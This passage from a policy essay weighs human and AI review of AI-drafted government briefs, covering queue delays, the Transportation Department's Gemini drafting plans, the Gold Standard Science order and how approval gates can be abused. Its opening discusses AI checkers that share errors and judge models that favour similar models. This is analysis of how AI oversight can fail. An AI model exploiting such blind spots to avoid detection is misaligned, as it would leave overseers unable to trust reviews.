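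Evidence from ordinary questions is less reassuring, since different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

Shared errors could make a second model a much weaker check. As a rough example, suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and the second flags any answer that differs from its own. If their errors were independent and each question had three wrong options, the second model would miss only about 3% of the first one's errors. If the second model were instead wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and picked the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, as in the tests by Kim and colleagues, it would miss 30% of the errors.

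That is still a detection rate of 70%, better than many of the human reviewers described earlier, and the second model would wrongly flag only about 6% of correct answers. In the cost model, a cheaper review can be less accurate and still be worth doing. An AI check costs very little, so even a mediocre checker is worth having for some outputs. The errors the models share are a reason not to rely on an AI check alone, and a third model may find few of them.

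A department should test an AI checker before relying on it, but a test that uses planted errors may overstate how well the checker works. A model may easily notice a wrong sum that an official inserted by hand. A harder test would use mistakes that models made in earlier briefs and that people or later events exposed.

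## What waiting costs, and who controls the approval

Even a quick check delays correct advice, and whoever runs the check can delay it further. The argument's fourth premise is that measurement and approval prevent more harm than the wait for them causes. Whether this holds depends on how fast the advice loses its value, how many competent reviewers there are, and who can refuse approval.

### When late advice costs lives

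On 16 June 2020, the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. The British government cleared the drug for hospital use the same day.

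If 1,000 patients on ventilators and 3,000 on oxygen could start the drug each week, it would save about 208 of them, by the trial's figures. The results appeared in a medical journal on 17 July, so a rule against acting before journal publication would have led to about 920 preventable deaths, compared with about one from an hour of checking.

This is a good argument against long fixed waiting periods, but not against approval. Named researchers stated the uncertainty and vouched for the result, and the country's chief medical officers endorsed it within hours. In the same spring, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, on thin evidence. It withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after RECOVERY found that the drug didn't reduce deaths.

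Spending an hour checking an AI summary of the dexamethasone result could also have been worth the delay. Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% of those who received the drug died, compared with 14.0% of those who didn't. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial showed no benefit for these patients. If a chatbot had shortened "reduces deaths in patients who need oxygen" to "reduces deaths in COVID patients", doctors might have given the drug to people it could harm.

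Most ministerial briefs lose their value more slowly. In the earlier example, reviewing 100 briefs gave the department a net gain of about 42 units from about 90 good briefs. That gain disappears if waiting reduces the value of each good brief by 47%, which takes about 23 days if a brief loses 2% of its original value each day and less than five days if it loses 10%.

### More drafts than reviewers

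The wait also depends on how many drafts arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, where drafts arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a draft spends on average

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

weeks in the queue and under review, where *μ* is the number of drafts the office can review in a week and *λ* the number that arrive. If an office can review 10 a week and 8 arrive, the average is half a week. With 9.5 it is two weeks, and with 9.9 it is ten. If AI tools raise the number to 30, the backlog grows by 20 every week and passes 1,000 within a year, unless the office cuts the time it spends on each draft to a third.

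The US Department of Transportation may face this problem. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone."

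At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gemini produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Some staff understood that their job would be to proofread. Since January 2025, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

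The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May, already requires a quality check and a legal check for each rule. Five offices, including those for policy, budget and public affairs, then ordinarily review the rule before it goes to the Secretary for approval. The offices should comment within 7 days, and the drafters should resolve the comments within another 14. If everyone used the full time, only 9 of Zerzan's 30 days would remain for thinking of the rule, drafting it, and checking its quality and legality.

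A policy from the Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final official document. The policy sets no minimum time or uncertainty limit for this human approval.

American law also requires agencies to give reasons for their rules. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" and "capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. It must also consider the public's comments. Ascher and Lewis doubt that a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting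 team once led by Elon Musk, would have met these requirements. The plan allowed 12 minutes of human review for each AI-written proposal to repeal a rule and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or less than three hours for a million comments.

Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls such arguments reasonable but untested in court, and adds that proper oversight of an AI draft could take about as much human effort as ordinary rulemaking. If he is right, most of the promised saving would not occur. Bridget Dooling, a law professor who once worked in the White House office that reviews regulations, said "When it comes to reasoning, we can't outsource it" at an event covered by Government Executive (2025).

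The advocacy group Public Citizen would keep AI out of rulemaking altogether, according to Skerry (2026). That would leave a smaller staff to do the same work by hand. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that agencies will keep using language models under later administrations, because officials often have to write long, dense documents and the models write quickly and sometimes very well. Better models would weaken the objection that drafts contain mistakes, but they would probably lengthen the queue for approval, because more drafts would be worth reading.

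An office can also make approving an AI's output easier than rejecting it. SweetREX is an AI tool that American agencies have used to find regulations to repeal. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, staff had to justify any disagreement with its recommendations in writing. A reviewer with 12 minutes has time to agree but not to research and write an objection.

A department could instead limit the number of drafts to what its reviewers can read properly. Software could first remove drafts with invented references, and reviewers could start with those that affect the most people. Some useful drafts would be delayed or never appear. But signing them unread would leave them unreviewed, and the limit would at least show the finance ministry how much useful work is delayed or lost when there are too few reviewers.

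### Who may hold a finding back

A minister with the power to reject an inaccurate brief can also use it to reject an embarrassing one. The objection that human approval allows political control needs only two premises. The first is that the people who grant approval often have a stake in the result, and the second is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal was about quality or politics. Governments' approval of climate summaries shows that the first premise is realistic, even when authors can defend their text during the approval meeting.

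On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on how federal agencies use science. It defines "Gold Standard Science" by nine qualities, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and openness about error and uncertainty. Employees who use science in decisions must document its uncertainties, including how they propagate through any models. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only when those assumptions are required by law or otherwise pertinent. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings, with some exceptions.

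The order puts a "senior appointee", usually a political one, in charge of the process for handling alleged violations. The appointee may consult scientific experts when designing the process but doesn't have to. The process must include ways to correct scientific information, and the appointee may refer employees for discipline if they also broke agency policy. The order doesn't set an uncertainty limit or require approval before release.

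The administration's case rests on examples of agencies misusing science. The National Marine Fisheries Service based an opinion on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought was "very likely" wrong. According to the order, the agency's proposed measures could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. A federal appeals court overturned the opinion. In the order, the administration also objects that a teachers' union edited official guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, and that agencies used an improbable scenario of very high coal use to assess climate change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust.

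Scientists can agree with much of this. NIH is the main US funder of medical research, and its plan, *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), presents the order as support for work the agency already valued, such as training researchers to make their results reproducible.

Critics object mainly to who enforces the order. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objects that the order does nothing to prevent political interference before agencies release findings, and that a political appointee decides which findings need to be "corrected". The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) notes that the order revoked Biden-era policies meant to reduce such interference. The order tells agencies to protect dissenting views, but that protection will be weak if the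 appointee decides what counts as dissent and what counts as a violation.

A year later, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, accused agencies of invoking the standard to remove scientific information from public view and cast doubt on established science. They work for a group that monitors environmental data and openly oppose the policy. Separately, the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit in its administrator's office. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that an official acknowledged that the administration's priorities influence the research.

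Both sides object to people with a stake in the result influencing scientific advice, a union in one case and political appointees in the other. Under the division of labour suggested earlier, elected politicians would decide how much harm an error does, and technical staff would estimate how likely the error is. An appointee who can correct the science can influence both judgments.

Suppose a £10 million barrier would prevent a flood that has a 2% chance of happening and would do £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £20 million, so the barrier is worth building. A brief that left out the flood as "highly unlikely" would make the barrier look like a waste of money. The order allows unlikely scenarios that are "pertinent", as this one is, but someone has to judge which scenarios qualify, and the appointee may later have to decide whether that judgment broke the rules.

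### Demanding certainty as a way to do nothing

Doubt can delay a decision even if nobody suppresses anything. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies fought the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The companies paid for research, stressed open questions and told the public that the link remained unproven. They didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe. A 1969 memo from one of the companies reads, "Doubt is our product." Some scientists who had worked with the industry later used similar arguments against action on acid rain and global warming.

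The campaign often relied on true statements, since every study has limits and scientists disagree. A release gate with an uncertainty limit could make this tactic part of an official process, because opponents of a measure would only have to keep the estimated reliability below the limit to block release.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is an 80% chance that a food additive is harmful. Banning a harmless additive would cause a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a harmful one on sale would cause a loss of 4. Under the earlier rule for setting a limit, the ministry should ban the additive if the chance of harm is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 from a ban and 3.2 from doing nothing. But if the ministry's gate requires 95% confidence before anyone may advise that the additive is harmful, it blocks the advice. The additive then stays on sale without anyone having to show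 that it is safe, even though the chance that it is safe is only 20%. The gate leads to the worse decision whenever the chance of harm is between 20% and 95%. As with the earlier storm warning, a fixed 95% limit doesn't account for the harm done by withholding advice.

The ministry could apply the same limit to the case for doing nothing. Neither "the additive is harmful" nor "the additive is safe" would then pass, so the brief would have to report the 80% and the two costs. The minister could still decide against a ban, but would have to defend the decision using those figures.

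The Transportation Department's procedures treat new regulation and deregulation differently. An office proposing a new regulation that the law doesn't require should commission studies if data are missing, unless there is an urgent safety need. For deregulation, offices must look for measurable savings or explain why they can't measure them, but the same paragraph doesn't require them to commission studies of the benefits lost. The department defends stricter procedures for costly rules by saying that these rules impose the greatest costs on the public. That concern is reasonable, but repealing a safety rule can also harm the public by causing injuries.

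American courts have been more even-handed. In 1981 the department's road safety agency dropped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. In the 1983 *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency therefore needed reasons to repeal a rule, just as it did to make one. An AI draft can easily leave out an option in the same way, without a proofreader noticing.

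Uncertainty can also be misused to justify action. A government could defend almost any restriction by pointing to a worst case, which is the order's complaint about the whales. Lobster crews put out of work by an implausible projection have lost income, so an approval process should account for the harm from acting as well as from waiting.

### Unofficial chatbots and free speech

Requiring human approval for government AI outputs doesn't stop people from asking their own chatbots. If a health ministry takes three weeks to answer a question, many people will get an answer elsewhere within seconds.

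Suppose 95% of a ministry's unreviewed answers are right, and 90% of people with a question use them. The rest ask a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, so 94.5% of all the answers people get are right. Requiring human approval raises the ministry's accuracy to 98% but delays its answers, so some people switch to the chatbot. If fewer than about 56% of people still use the ministry, the answers people get are less accurate overall than before, even though the ministry's own answers have improved.

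Officials can also bypass the approved tool if its queue is long. A civil servant can use a private AI account on her phone and paste the answer into a brief, so the department loses both the check and its record that AI was involved. A fast route for low-risk work would reduce the temptation, and checking all finished briefs, whether or not AI was used, would catch some of the remaining problems.

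Applying the gate to everyone, including chatbot companies, newspapers and campaigners, would be prior restraint, a rule that people need official permission before they may publish. The poet John Milton argued against such licensing in 1644, and the US Supreme Court presumes prior restraint unconstitutional. In 1971 the court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

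The objection runs roughly as follows.

1. A licensing official will sometimes block true statements.
2. The public can't protest against blocking a statement it has never seen.
3. Penalties after publication can deter many harmful falsehoods without hiding true statements from everyone.

Therefore, the state shouldn't require permission to publish, even if a lot of what people publish is false.

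Even if a chatbot has no right to free speech, which is contested, a general gate would still affect the rights of a campaigner who publishes its report on road charges and of the people who want to read it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The third premise is weaker, since liability can't restore a vote that someone lost because of a false deadline. This might justify narrow rules on statements about how to vote, but not requiring a licence for every AI-assisted article on pensions.

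The censorship objection has little force against an approval requirement for a government's own publications, because the requirement doesn't restrict what anyone else publishes. It could also cover consultants through their contracts, just as agencies must hold contractors to the Gold Standard order's rules where practicable. But it shouldn't stop a government scientist from describing her own published research in public, or it would become a way to silence her.

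### Making a gate harder to abuse

A deadline limits delay, but its effect depends on what happens to an unreviewed brief when it passes. If the brief goes out automatically, busy reviewers can let everything through by doing nothing. If it stays blocked, a minister can suppress it without refusing it. A better rule would pass the brief to a named senior official, who must release or refuse it within a day. The official would need time to review these briefs properly, so the department should also count how many it passes on.

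In emergencies, publication can come before approval. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration can issue emergency rules without the approval of the Secretary's office, which reviews them no later than publication. AI-written storm warnings could also go out before approval, with a notice that nobody has checked them yet. Such a provisional release needs an expiry date, or the department may never check it. The Transportation Department already discourages interim rules issued without public comment and expects its offices to replace them as soon as possible.

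Provisional release suits advice that people can easily reverse. A provisional traffic estimate for a new tram line can be wrong for a week without much harm, but a provisional notice that cancels someone's benefits may leave them unable to pay the rent.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for one person to push through a bad brief, but it also gives more people the power to block a good one. If two reviewers work independently, and each catches 60% of errors and wrongly refuses 2% of sound briefs, together they catch 84% of errors and wrongly refuse about 4% of sound briefs. But if five offices must sign, and each independently has a 10% chance of blocking an unwelcome finding, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. A department could therefore give two people the power to refuse and let other offices attach written objections that don't stop publication.

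Suppression is harder to hide if whoever approves the briefs has to publish reasons for each refusal. If a ministry refuses 30% of the briefs that criticise its policy and 5% of those that support it, either the critical briefs were worse or the ministry is using its approval power to suppress criticism. Published reasons would let outsiders judge which. A minister might reply that civil servants need privacy to give frank advice, so for internal briefs the ministry could publish the reasons after the decision, with secret details removed. The Gold Standard order doesn't require the appointee to publish reasons for a correction.

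An author should be able to appeal to somebody the minister can't dismiss, such as an auditor who reports to parliament. The Gold Standard order offers little independent review, because the agency's internal process is normally the only way to deal with alleged violations, and outsiders can't use the order to sue. The Transportation Department does let any member of the public petition for a review of an existing rule. Urgent appeals also need deadlines, because an appeal that takes six months is useless for a brief that a minister needs on Friday.

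Correcting errors later causes the least delay, and it can also fix errors that an approval check missed. But it depends on someone noticing the error and reaching the people who relied on it. The Transportation Department ordinarily reviews a rule only every ten years, or every five for the most expensive rules, so these reviews can't be the main way to find mistakes.

Finding the cause of an error also requires records. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Under its AI policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff save them as official records, but the public typically has 60 days to comment on a significant rule. If a commenter finds a false claim in week eight, the department should be able to look up whether it came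 from Gemini, the prompt or an employee's edit, and which other drafts repeat it.
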